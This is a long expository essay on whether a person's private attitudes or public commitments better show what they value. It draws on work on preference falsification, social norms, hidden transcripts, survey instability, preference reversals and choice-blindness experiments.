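# Whether private attitudes or public commitments better represent what a person values

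## What is being compared when private attitudes are set against public commitments?

A private attitude is what a person favours or opposes when no one whose reaction matters to them is watching. A public commitment is a value or norm that a person upholds before others and that others can hold them to. The two often differ. For example, a manager may praise a policy at a staff meeting and complain about it at home, or a man may tell his friends that he has given up alcohol but still want a drink. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and political scientists disagree about which of the two, if either, represents what the person values in such cases. The answer matters to anyone who must act on another person's values, such as election officials counting votes or engineers building AI systems that learn from what people say and choose.

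Some of the disagreement is about words. "Attitude", "preference" and "value" mean different things in neighbouring disciplines, and writers use "private" for several things that don't always occur together.

### Attitudes, preferences and values

Psychologists generally use "attitude" to mean a leaning for or against something, such as a liking for liquorice or disapproval of the death penalty. Voas (2014), in *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes*, finds this too loose. He thinks it perverse to prefer liquorice to chocolate, but does not mind if his neighbour does. He does think it wrong for the neighbour to play loud music at two in the morning, even if the noise does not bother Voas himself. He would keep the word "attitude" for judgements like the one about music, which apply to everybody. The looser sense suits this report better, because people hide cravings and dislikes from one another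 as well as moral opinions. Still, his example shows that someone can sincerely hold that a thing is wrong while having no personal objection to it.

A preference ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats this ranking as an agent's evaluation, whereas the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri ties preference to choice in *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of *Norms in the Wild*. Her example is a person who adores chocolate ice cream but orders vanilla because of an allergy. That person likes chocolate more but prefers vanilla. By this definition, a mother who dislikes hitting her child, but does it only because her neighbours would otherwise look down on her, has a preference for hitting that is conditional on what they think. So a person can "prefer" something they are privately against, and people who argue about somebody's true preferences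 may only be using different definitions.

Values are broader than either private attitudes or public commitments. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes them as beliefs tied to feelings, which concern desirable goals and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people. They also apply across situations. The European Social Survey (2023), which uses Schwartz's conception, gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. In this sense, support for equality is a value, while support for a particular law meant to promote equality is an attitude. Valuing something therefore means treating it as worth caring about and as a guide for judging one's own conduct, not merely wanting it. Someone who values honesty, for example, may be ashamed of a lie that nobody discovered.

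Schwartz adds that people rank their values and mostly notice them when two conflict. His list of ten basic values includes conformity and security alongside benevolence and self-direction, so a person who goes along with the crowd is not necessarily betraying their values, since conformity may be one of them.

### Norms and commitments

Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that most people who matter to them follow it and that most of those people think they ought to. Queueing is an everyday example. If a latecomer pays the first person in line to let him in ahead of her, everyone behind her waits longer and feels entitled to protest.

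A rule that is a social norm for some people is a moral rule for others, who would keep it whatever anyone else did. Bicchieri's example is fairness. A person may feel guilty about openly taking the larger share of some money, yet keep all of it when the choice is hidden and the other party is unaware. Fairness is then a social norm for that person, but they may still value it. Bicchieri allows that people may stop returning favours once they no longer expect others to do so, while still believing that everyone should return them in a well-functioning society.

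Commitment has a strict sense and a looser one. *The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) describes the strict sense that philosophers use: one person assures another that she will do something, the other acknowledges it, both know this has happened, and the first is now obliged to act. If Susie tells Jennifer that she will collect the children from school and Jennifer says fine, Susie is obliged to collect them. People also make commitments to themselves, and they can feel committed without any assurance, as when two factory workers have smoked together at every coffee break for years and one of them fails to turn up.

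Public commitments, as defined above, include more than promises. Someone who has spoken up for equality at work for ten years hasn't promised anyone anything, but colleagues can fairly call her a hypocrite if she pays women less than men.

### Four contrasts that people run together

The distinction between *private and public* concerns who is watching. The relevant audience is what Bicchieri calls a reference network, the people whose conduct and opinions bear on a given decision. They need not be present, so someone who is physically alone may still not be acting privately in this sense. Bicchieri describes a man who had lived in Milan for twenty years and killed his daughter over family honour. He was thinking of relatives and friends in his Pakistani village and was not concerned with what his Italian neighbours thought.

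The distinction between *stated and revealed* preferences concerns the kind of evidence. Stated preferences are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences are what their choices suggest. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him. The ice cream example shows one difficulty, since the order for vanilla looks the same whether the customer dislikes chocolate or is allergic to it. People can also act more tolerantly than their stated views suggest. Voas recalls a classic 1934 study in which American hotel and restaurant staff almost never refused to serve a Chinese couple, although they endorsed a policy of turning such guests away. The awkwardness of refusing someone in person may explain their conduct as well as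 any private goodwill, so the conduct isn't necessarily a truer sign of what they valued.

The distinction between *expressed and elicited* values concerns who prompts the statement. People volunteer expressed values in front of others, while a researcher draws out elicited ones with a question, a task or a confidential interview. Elicited answers vary in how private they are. In the British Social Attitudes survey, which Voas examines, interviewers ask many of the questions in person and leave a further questionnaire for people to fill in and post back. Questions also vary in how directly they address their subject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) explains, a researcher can ask directly what someone thinks of black people, or ask what they think of a man called Darnell, a name that Americans associate with black men, and infer the racial attitude from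 the answer.

The distinction between *conscious* and *automatic* responses is about how they arise. Automatic responses occur without attention and are hard to suppress. Psychologists look for them with tools such as the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words or faces into paired categories as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when "male" shares a key with "career" than when "female" does shows an automatic association between men and careers.

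Evidence now weighs against the view, once held by many researchers, that such associations are unconscious. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, trace this challenge to a 2014 study by Hahn and others, whose participants predicted their own results on five IATs about social groups before taking them. *Awareness and Calibration* puts the median correlation between a participant's predictions and scores in that study at .65, where 1 would be a perfect match. So a person can be quite aware of a reaction that they did not choose and cannot easily stop.

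A secret ballot shows that these contrasts are separate. It is private, because nobody watches the voter, but it is also a statement of whom they favour, made in answer to an official question and usually with some thought. A vote is also a choice, as an economist might object, but it is an unusual one. A single ballot almost never settles who wins, so voters do not get a candidate just by marking the name, as diners get a dish by ordering it.

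| Example | Is anyone who matters watching? | Words or choices? | Unprompted or asked for? | Deliberate or automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking a secret ballot | No | Words | Asked for | Deliberate |
| Ordering water at a work dinner | Yes | Choice | Unprompted | Deliberate |
| Answering an interviewer at the door | Perhaps | Words | Asked for | Mostly deliberate |
| Tensing at a stranger's footsteps | No | Neither | Unprompted | Automatic |

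### What "represents" can mean

Saying that an attitude or a commitment represents what a person values may mean that it predicts what the person will do. By that standard, private attitudes have a mixed record. Bicchieri reports that general attitudes correlate weakly with behaviour, if at all, although attitudes about the specific act correlate more strongly. People's beliefs about what others approve of tend to matter more. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) reviews twenty years of work with the IAT and similar measures of automatic associations, and concludes that they also predict behaviour weakly and add almost nothing to what people say about themselves. A public commitment may well predict behaviour better than a private attitude does, because the people who heard it are still there to notice whether the person keeps it.

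The claim may instead be about which attitude is the person's own, as opposed to a pose, a habit or an intrusion. Philosophers disagree about what makes an attitude someone's own. According to one well-known family of answers, it depends on whether the person approves of the attitude on reflection. Philosophers also disagree about what valuing is. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) distinguishes a surface-account from a layer-account. On the surface-account, to value something is just to be disposed to act, feel and deliberate in the ways typical of valuing it. On the layer-account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable and causes those dispositions.

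The test case is Barak, who was an attentive partner to Abby until a long run of troubles left him seriously depressed. He no longer makes an effort when they quarrel, her good and bad news hardly affects him, and he forgets her needs. He still says, sincerely, that he values the relationship. The surface-account implies that he has stopped valuing it, while the layer-account allows that he may be right.

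The claim may instead be about what others should count when they act for the person, as a guardian, a legislator or a doctor does. Economists face this question whenever they try to work out what would make people better off, because people's choices are often inconsistent. Jahn and Beck argue that in most of this work, known as behavioural welfare economics, economists assume the layer-account without admitting it.

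Some of these claims can be true of a person while others are false at the same time. Barak will probably neglect the relationship this month. Whether he still values it depends on the account of valuing. A counsellor deciding what to help him protect could reasonably go by what he says, while expecting him to do little about it for now.

### The greengrocer, the drinker and the egalitarian

A well-known example of a public display without belief behind it comes from Václav Havel's *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), an essay on life under communist rule by the Czech playwright who later became president. A greengrocer puts a sign in his shop window reading "Workers of the world, unite!" The enterprise headquarters delivered it with his vegetables, and he displays it because everyone does and because refusing could bring trouble. Havel reads the sign as a message to the man's superiors and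 any informers that he is obedient and should be left in peace. Havel remarks that the greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign saying he was afraid, whereas the lofty slogan lets him hide his motive, even from himself.

Havel's greengrocer is indifferent to the slogan, not secretly anti-communist. His show of enthusiasm fits what the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification", which means publicly conveying a preference that differs from one's private one because of social pressure. Privately, he wants a quiet life, which could come under security on Schwartz's list. Havel was also describing a type, and he inferred what shopkeepers thought from the circumstances they lived in.

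A drinker has told his family and friends that he will never drink again. Some evenings, when he is alone, he badly wants a drink, and he might have one if nobody would find out. Michael and colleagues point out that commitments make people predictable even when their desires fluctuate. His wish for a drink is therefore no surprise to anyone who understands that he made the pledge because he expected the wish to come back.

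A person may support equality in public and notice prejudice in herself. In a common philosophical example, Frank believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home, yet he distrusts feedback from female colleagues. Frank may never notice his prejudice, but Jesse Jackson, the American civil rights leader, noticed his own. *Implicit Bias and the Unconscious* quotes him as saying that nothing was more painful to him at that stage of his life than to hear footsteps behind him in the street, think of robbery, then look round, see a white person and feel relieved.

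Most people initially side with the greengrocer's private indifference over his sign, but with the drinker's pledge over his thirst. Many side with the egalitarian's principles, though some suspect that her prejudice shows what she really values. One reason for the difference is who chose the words. The enterprise headquarters sent the greengrocer his slogan, while the drinker chose his own pledge to resist the desire that now opposes it. The private attitudes also differ in kind, since the greengrocer lacks conviction, the drinker has a craving, and the egalitarian has an automatic reaction. Even when alone, the drinker wants both to drink and to stay sober, and the egalitarian is dismayed by her flicker of prejudice. The greengrocer feels no such conflict about the unity of the workers.

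The reactions also depend on the details of each case. A drinker whose employer made him take the pledge to keep his job starts to resemble the greengrocer, as does an egalitarian who speaks up for equality only when promotions are due. A greengrocer who joined the party at twenty out of sincere belief and now puts the sign up without thinking is harder to classify.

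## Why treat the private attitude as the real one?

Most people take the greengrocer's indifference more seriously than his sign because they can see what the sign was for. The same reasoning, applied generally, gives an argument for the private attitude:

1. What people say in public responds to rewards and punishments.
2. A statement that responds to rewards and punishments is poor evidence of what the speaker values.
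3. The private attitude does not respond to them, since nobody is watching who could hand them out.
4. So the private attitude represents what a person values better than the public statement does.

The argument partly resembles Rousseau's picture of sincerity, in which people are most themselves when they stop performing for others, but its modern form draws on Timur Kuran's work on preference falsification. Its first premise, that people sometimes misrepresent their private views in public, is hard to dispute. Loren Lomasky, reviewing Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, imagines an employee at his boss's dinner party who thinks poorly of the food and the guests but, when asked, says he is delighted to be there. Some of Kuran's own examples are much graver. According to Cass Sunstein's review of the book in The New Republic, the Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously to denounce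 Boris Pasternak for writing *Doctor Zhivago*, although its members widely admired him and the novel.

The other premises and the conclusion need more defence. The conclusion depends on the assumption that a person values whatever remains once the pressure has gone. The drinker still wants a drink when nobody is watching, but he does not treat that desire as a guide to how he should live.

### What people would say without pressure

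Kuran defines a private preference, in a passage that Econlib quotes, as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures". Many people never get the chance to test this hypothetical. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), a paper on why revolutions take everyone by surprise, Kuran equates a private preference with the position the person would take in a secret ballot. He takes this preference as given and leaves aside where it came from.

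In *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Eric Rasmusen (1996) explains Kuran's account with a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the scale measures how heavily a town should tax cars. One resident would like the tax set at 30, so her intrinsic utility, the benefit she gets from the outcome itself, is highest there. Her neighbours think best of people who say 70, so her reputational utility is highest there. Kuran assumes that her expressive utility, the satisfaction of speaking for herself, is also highest at 30. If she cares little about her reputation, she may say 30. If she cannot affect the decision and does not mind being insincere, she may say 70. If she gives weight to all three, she will probably say something in between.

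In Kuran's 1989 paper, the discomfort of insincerity grows with the distance between what people want and what they say. He uses this to explain the last months of the Shah of Iran's rule. As his fall came to seem likely, many of the Shah's supporters switched to Ayatollah Khomeini, but some stayed loyal at great danger to themselves even after the Shah had gone. Kuran's model implies that the last to switch were those who privately preferred the Shah most, so their public loyalty was excellent evidence of what they wanted. The second premise therefore holds only for statements that the speaker stood to gain by making. A statement that requires a sacrifice can be better evidence than a private remark, which requires none. The premise also fits the drinker badly, because when he made the pledge, he wanted his family's reactions to influence him.

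Kuran's assumption about expressive utility is weaker than it looks. Rasmusen points out that many people have no wish to express themselves, and that those who do may want to stand out. If everyone else in the town also favours 30, a resident who wants to show her individuality might do better to demand 100. She may also exaggerate for effect, such as by arguing for 0 in a small meeting where most people lean towards 60, in the hope of getting 30. Lomasky adds that people disguise their preferences to amuse others, to seem bold, or for the listener's own good. Nobody is forcing these people, so removing the pressure would not make them say what they want. A defender of the private attitude can repair the definition by asking what someone would say with no listener to impress or influence. Lomasky considers a similar alternative, based on what a person reveals to themselves.

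Actions raise a similar difficulty. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), Kuran describes a man who joins a riot against the government. His choice shows that he would rather riot than not, but perhaps only because he thinks staying out is dangerous. But people who go along with a group aren't always yielding to it. Rasmusen mentions diners in a Korean restaurant who let one person choose the dishes because they trust that person's judgement more than their own.

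### Preference inversion

So far, pressure has changed only what people say. A stronger version of the argument holds that threats can make people disown what they want even to themselves, which is called preference inversion. Subordinate male chimpanzees hide their sexual interest from a dominant male, who would attack them if he noticed. People in a community that punishes any sign of sexual interest have a similar reason to hide theirs, and it is easier to hide an interest they do not admit to themselves. They may come to believe sincerely that they do not want sex, or that the desire is a temptation from outside. They then profess the opposite of what they want, because the community threatens people who want it.

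Proponents of preference inversion use it to explain why some people who condemn sex outside marriage keep having it and bitterly regretting it. On this view, their conduct shows that they want it, and they regret it because others taught them to fear it. Proponents also point to people who grew up hearing that sex was dirty and still find it difficult after marrying, when the same community approves. If those people had learned only to wait, the difficulty should have ended with the wedding.

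This version makes the hidden want more important, but it also weakens the link between that want and the private attitude. Someone whose preference has inverted will condemn the desire even in a confidential interview or when alone. The argument now treats as real what the person would have favoured if nobody had ever threatened them, rather than what they favour in private. No interview or ballot can directly show that hypothetical preference.

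Critics reply that an attitude not shaped by pressure may merely be untrained. For example, a child may want to eat sweets all day and feel his parents' rule against it as coercion. But he hasn't learned what a diet of sweets is like, and his wish isn't more authentic just because the rule didn't shape it. If he decides as an adult to eat as many sweets as he likes, he may end up finding them disgusting except in small amounts. His parents' rule would then have been closer to his eventual preference than his early wish was.

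Defenders of preference inversion answer that moralised bans often create the craving they are meant to control. Confectioners advertise desserts as "sinful" because the word helps sell them, and a small child who is free to eat sweets may leave them unfinished and ask for dinner. Critics respond that nobody advertises broccoli as sinful, and that the word works for dessert because people were already inclined to eat more of it than was good for them.

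One defender of the theory accepts that some pressure passes on real wisdom, and proposes four questions for telling it from the harmful kind:

- Does the pressure help people achieve their other goals, or does it leave them in lasting conflict with themselves?
- Do people who fully adopt the norm do better in the part of life it governs?
- When someone breaks it, do they get open criticism they can learn from, or do they go through cycles of shame and indulgence?
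- Does the system depend on hypocrisy to survive, or is hypocrisy just a sign that it is working badly?

These are sensible questions to ask about a norm, but they are less useful for judging an individual. One person from a strict religious home may marry happily and feel no shame about sex, while another from a more relaxed home may have sex before marriage and feel guilty for years. The questions also rely on the person's "other goals", which pressure may have shaped too. Someone who uses them is checking whether an attitude fits with the rest of the person's life, instead of looking for one that pressure never influenced. A public commitment could pass that check as well as a private wish could.

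### Audiences behind the scenes

The third premise requires a place where nobody who matters is watching. The political scientist James Scott studied the closest thing to such a place among slaves in the United States, serfs in Russia and members of subordinate castes. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he calls the deference they showed their masters the public transcript. The hidden transcript is what they said and did out of their masters' sight, including songs, jokes, gossip and rituals that contradicted the deference. He writes, in a sentence that *Thought Provokers* quotes, that "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask", by which he means that the public performance is least informative where the danger is greatest.

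This strongly supports the first premise, but a serf who jokes about the master also has an audience. The other serfs can admire him for it and shun someone who speaks well of the master. An angry song in the slave quarters may therefore exaggerate the singer's hostility, just as a bow in the master's house exaggerates his respect. Scott calls both transcripts, and neither is a record of what someone thinks when alone.

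Answers given in confidential interviews can also be falsified. Econlib reports that researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 1,452 students there and at the University of Michigan, and that 88 per cent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did to succeed socially or academically. One reader asked whether that answer might itself be a falsified preference. Another remarked that students who adjust their opinions to please professors might do the same for professors who interview them.

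A defender of the private attitude can reply that the argument needs only a comparison between settings. A master can flog a serf and the other serfs cannot, so what the serf tells them is probably closer to what he thinks than what he tells his master. It also helps if a person's audiences want to hear different things. If a student gives the same opinion to her parents, her professor and her friends, and each would prefer a different one, she is unlikely to have shaped it for any of them. This reply works less well for someone whose family, friends and employer all want to hear the same thing.

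Treating the private attitude as the real one also assumes that people use private settings to state what they think. According to *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026), people are no less authentic on the "front stage" of social life than on the back stage, where they work out contradictions and prepare for the next performance. A woman who tells a friend that she no longer believes in her party may have reached a conclusion, or she may be trying out a thought that she will reject by morning. A researcher who overheard only that conversation could not tell which she was doing.

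### Reticence is not falsification

People also keep much of their private life to themselves without misrepresenting it. Thomas Nagel argues in his essay "Concealment and Exposure" that social life would be impossible otherwise, because everyone's inner life is far too chaotic to display. D'Arcy explains in *Concealment And Exposure* that Nagel does not regard this restraint as dishonest, since people know and share the norms of non-disclosure. A dinner guest who says nothing about the host's new haircut has not deceived anyone about it. According to Mahon in *Secrets vs. Lies*, most people similarly think it is generally permissible to keep a secret but generally wrong to lie. Falsification, by contrast, involves trying to manipulate what others believe about one's motives or dispositions, according to Kuran in *Private Truths, Public Lies*.

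Japanese distinguishes *honne*, a person's real feelings and wishes, from *tatemae*, the position they present in public, often because the occasion calls for it. A manager who promises to give a proposal careful thought may be turning it down, and a colleague who knows the convention will understand this, as the manager expects. An outsider who took the promise literally would call it a lie.

Much of what people withhold is too slight to count as a value. If a man finds his colleague's laugh irritating and never mentions it, he hides a private attitude, but courtesy may be what he cares about. In cases like this, the contrast between a true private attitude and a false public one does not hold. Nagel thinks people have enough control over their public selves to identify with them, at least in part.

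The defender's best answer is to narrow the argument to cases where someone conveys something false under pressure. But a shared convention isn't enough to show that a case falls outside the narrower argument. Everyone who passed the greengrocer's shop understood why shops displayed slogans, and Havel did not regard the sign as good manners. The consequences of declining to take part matter. A guest who doesn't praise the soup causes a moment's awkwardness, whereas a greengrocer who doesn't display the sign could get into trouble with the authorities.

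Nagel defends privacy without arguing that private attitudes are the real ones. Gardner, in *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*, describes Nagel's idea of civility as one in which liberals leave people's private attitudes alone, including illiberal ones. D'Arcy objects that this shelters a sexist employer's contempt for the women who work for him. Even if Nagel is right that nobody should try to reform the employer's feelings, it doesn't follow that the contempt represents his values better than his public support for equal treatment does.

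### Private preferences that adapt to oppression

Although Kuran takes private preferences as given in his 1989 paper, his later book explains how pressure changes them. Sunstein illustrates this with someone who believes that girls should go to school but lives among people who find the idea offensive. Holding an opinion that everyone else thinks stupid or shocking is distressing, and the person may eventually give it up for relief. Over generations, an idea that people dare not voice can disappear from public discussion, and children who never hear it may never think of it. Kuran cites evidence from India that Hindu ideology helped make many untouchables accept their deprivations as fair.

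The third premise faces a serious problem from what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit what a person can get. A woman who says, alone and unafraid, that girls do not need schooling is reporting her private attitude accurately. No one is pressing her now, because earlier pressure already shaped that attitude.

Sunstein takes the objection further, concluding that public preferences are sometimes more authentic than private ones. A racist may have picked up his private views from his family or town without judging them for himself, and a taboo on voicing them may be a useful corrective. Some racists are also ashamed of their racism, and when such a man speaks up for equality, he may be saying what he believes to be right.

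One reason comes from Scott, who argues that observers have often mistaken a performance of acceptance for the real thing, and that subordinate groups are quite capable of criticising the order they live under. Caste is a main case for both Scott and Kuran. Both would expect an untouchable to defer to a Brahmin in public, so that deference cannot show how far the acceptance is genuine. What untouchables say among themselves is better evidence, but it could still sound more contented than they are, since Sunstein reports Kuran's view that the lower castes punish their own members for expressing discontent.

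A defender can also point out that every attitude has a social history. If outside influence disqualified an attitude, the reformer who learned at university to object to caste would be no better placed than the villager who learned at home to accept it. That is a fair reply, but it requires a way to tell good histories from bad ones, and knowing that an attitude is private does not provide one. A stronger reply is that the conclusion is only comparative. Whatever shaped the woman's private opinion about schooling has probably shaped her public statements too, and those are also subject to present pressure. However, this reply does not cover Sunstein's ashamed racist if he speaks up for equality out of conviction.

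### The search for an inner agent

Just as Kuran subtracts social pressure, economists who study inconsistent choices have tried to subtract mistakes. They treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them, an approach known as preference purification. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends it, lists conformity among the flaws that distort preferences, along with inattention and addiction. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In their view, economists attribute every inconsistency to the shell and assume the agent has coherent preferences, without explaining how the agent would arrive at them.

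In an experiment that Infante and colleagues draw on, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and the median student valued the mug at $3.12. The experimenters gave other students the mug first and asked at what price they would sell it back, and the median was $7.12. Psychologists can explain the gap, since losing something affects people more than gaining it, but that doesn't settle which figure is the true one. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. Again, it is unclear which snack they really preferred.

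Better reasoning might not remove the inconsistency. Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake from a cafeteria counter if it is prominently displayed. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and ask whether the cake's position would stop affecting his choice. They see no reason to assume it would, because they do not think errors of reasoning cause such choices.

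Removing social pressure may not reveal a single private attitude either. Pressure from others does not explain the gap between the two valuations of the mug, so removing it would not produce a single price. Without pressure, a person could likewise still give several answers to a political question, depending on how it is asked, as unstable survey answers also suggest. Still, Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are clear. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, we can reasonably assume that customers who pay more than they need to have made a mistake. The writers who denounced Pasternak are a fairly clear case too, if they had admired *Doctor Zhivago* before anyone asked them to vote. We can then conclude that the vote misrepresented their opinion of the book without assuming that each of them had a perfectly rational inner self.

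### What the greengrocer values

The argument works well against the greengrocer's sign, which is very poor evidence that he values the unity of the workers. It is harder to say what he does value. If the pressure were removed, as Kuran's definition requires, he would probably display only vegetables, which shows little beyond his lack of conviction about the slogan. He wants a quiet life, but that is why he displays the sign, just as Kuran's rioter may riot to stay safe. His public act therefore serves one private attitude while misrepresenting another. In a country without informers, he might hardly think about being left in peace. And if Havel is right that the slogan helps him hide his fear from himself, he might not mention that fear even to someone he trusted.

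What he did after the regime fell would not settle the matter either. Sunstein quotes a Hungarian who said, a year after the revolution there, that Communists had become impossible to find. By then, people who had once believed had good reason to keep quiet about it. A greengrocer who threw the sign away in 1990 might never have cared about the slogan, or he might have believed it at twenty and now preferred not to remember that he had.

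## Is there a settled private attitude to find?

A defender of the private attitude has to assume that a settled one exists. If a researcher promised Havel's greengrocer complete secrecy and asked what he thought about the unity of the workers, he would probably give an answer, but he might give a different one a month later, even if it was also secret. When political scientists ask the same people the same question twice, many change their answers, and the reasons are still disputed. Some of these people may have no opinion. Others may have several conflicting opinions, as the philosopher Denis Diderot would have expected, since he thought the mind was naturally unsteady. Still others may have a clear opinion but report it inconsistently.

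### Non-attitudes

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the American political scientist Philip Converse (1964) concluded that some people have no settled attitude on the questions they answer in surveys. He used a survey of the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. A person's answer in one round was a poor guide to their answer in the next. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have differed more than answers two years apart, but they differed about equally. Converse inferred that some people held a firm view on the question and kept it, while the rest answered out of politeness to the interviewer, choosing almost at random. Political scientists call an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question a non-attitude.

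Asking people in secret does not help if they have a non-attitude, meaning no settled view to report. In Kuran's account, a resident who says publicly that car tax should be 70 may privately favour 30. But if Converse is right about people like her, she may have no private figure at all, in which case her answer on a secret ballot is no closer to her values than what she tells her neighbours.

Critics replied that people's opinions are steadier than their answers, because survey questions are vague and people have to guess which box fits. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, doubt both explanations. In 53 online surveys, they asked the same people an identical either-or question twice, moments apart, with other questions in between. On average, 23 per cent changed their answer. Improving the wording and prompting people with the same ideas before each asking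 both made little difference.

Jenke and King think much of the inconsistency comes from randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and that nothing else was known about either candidate. People then voted for four separate offices. Anyone who wanted the best result should have chosen A every time, but about 45 per cent split their votes between A and B. These people knew which candidate was more likely to be better and still answered inconsistently, so an inconsistent answer does not prove that someone has no view.

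The 23 per cent figure fits two very different populations. If a person gives a particular answer with probability *p* each time, the chance that two answers differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This comes to 23 per cent if everyone has a favoured answer and gives it about 87 per cent of the time, in which case a researcher could find each person's private leaning by asking often enough. The figure is the same if 54 per cent of people always give the same answer and the other 46 per cent pick between the two answers at random, in which case nearly half have no leaning to find. In addition, most of Jenke and King's questions asked people to choose between invented candidates or policies, on which nobody could have had a settled view beforehand.

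### Answers drawn from mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, suggest that when people's answers to a question change, it is usually because they have too many thoughts about the issue rather than too few. They assume that most people have reasons, which they call considerations, for favouring each side of most issues. When asked a question, people recall some of these considerations, especially ones that recent events or earlier questions have brought to mind, and base their answer on them. If they recall different considerations next time, they may answer differently.

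In a book of long interviews by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, one subject, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee everyone an income. He thought that the rich mostly did not deserve their money, but he was angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. Sartori had two opinions, and the one he expressed depended on what he was thinking about, so a clearer question would not have uncovered a single hidden one.

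A Cold War experiment shows the same thing on a larger scale. When interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters, 37 per cent said yes. Interviewers first asked a second group whether Russia should admit American reporters, and most said it should. In that group, 73 per cent then said the United States should admit communist reporters. The earlier question presumably made them think about fairness. Calling either figure the true one would be odd, because people can sincerely dislike communism and also sincerely believe in equal treatment.

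Zaller and Feldman also report that when interviewers repeated questions after six months, only 45 to 55 per cent of people gave the same answer, although about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. But on the questions about Russia and government services, most changes were into or out of the middle and "unsure" categories. Only 13 per cent moved from wanting cooperation with Russia to wanting a tougher line, or the reverse, and 10 per cent switched sides on government services.

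This model makes it harder to treat privacy as the absence of influence. Suppose the resident who favours a car tax of 30 has just paid for a new gearbox. The next day she walks her daughter along a busy road and favours about 60. If her neighbours are with her and mention the traffic, she may say 70 and mean it. Her neighbours have changed what she is thinking about as well as what she would be embarrassed to say. Being alone with a ballot paper also brings some considerations to mind and leaves others out. Still, people whose considerations nearly all favour similar answers will answer in nearly the same way in every setting, and the model gives no reason to doubt that they have a private attitude.

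### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, instead of looking up a ranking they already have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the best-known evidence that people may choose one option but put a higher value on the one they rejected. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this in 1971 with pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a very good chance of a small prize, and the other a poor chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet when they had to pick, but often put a higher price on the riskier one when they priced each bet separately.

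The usual explanation is that people who have to name a sum of money focus mostly on the sums on offer, whereas people who simply choose give more weight to the chance of winning. They care about both, but they don't settle how much of one is worth how much of the other until they have to answer. The reversal occurred without an audience, as did the two prices for the coffee mug.

Values can conflict in the same way. A person who privately cares about both freedom and safety may have no fixed view of how much of one to give up for the other, so their answer about a curfew could imply a different trade-off from their answer about police spending. This differs from the emptiness Converse described, because the person does value both but lacks a ranking precise enough to answer such questions.

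### Defending an answer one never gave

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden used a magic trick to test how well people know their own opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Some participants rated general principles and others rated current controversies. A paper slip carrying several of the statements was lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed a second version underneath, which reversed the meaning of two statements they would later discuss. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to.

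The experimenters asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, two of which had been reversed. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Psychologists call this failure to notice the change "choice blindness". Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and all agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of what they first said. Participants missed about a third of the reversals even when their original answer was an emphatic 1 or 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals, although politically active people did better on current issues than on general principles.

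Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that opinions so easily reversed are not real, because that would mean half of Swedes had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Zaller and Feldman's model allows a less drastic reading, in which a person who on balance opposes surveillance already knows the arguments for it and can produce them on request.

The team tried a similar trick during the Swedish general election of 2010, as Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) report in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. They recruited 162 volunteers and, for most of them, secretly changed answers on issues such as petrol tax and health benefits so that their totals favoured the coalition they opposed. The participants corrected only 22 per cent of the changed answers they had to explain, and 92 per cent accepted the false total. When asked again how they meant to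 vote, 10 per cent switched firmly from one side to the other and 19 per cent went from a firm intention to being undecided. The headline figure of 48 per cent who were open to changing coalition is less impressive, because it includes 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after. Among those whom the trick did not sway, about half mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before, so their general loyalty seems to have been more stable than their opinions on particular policies.

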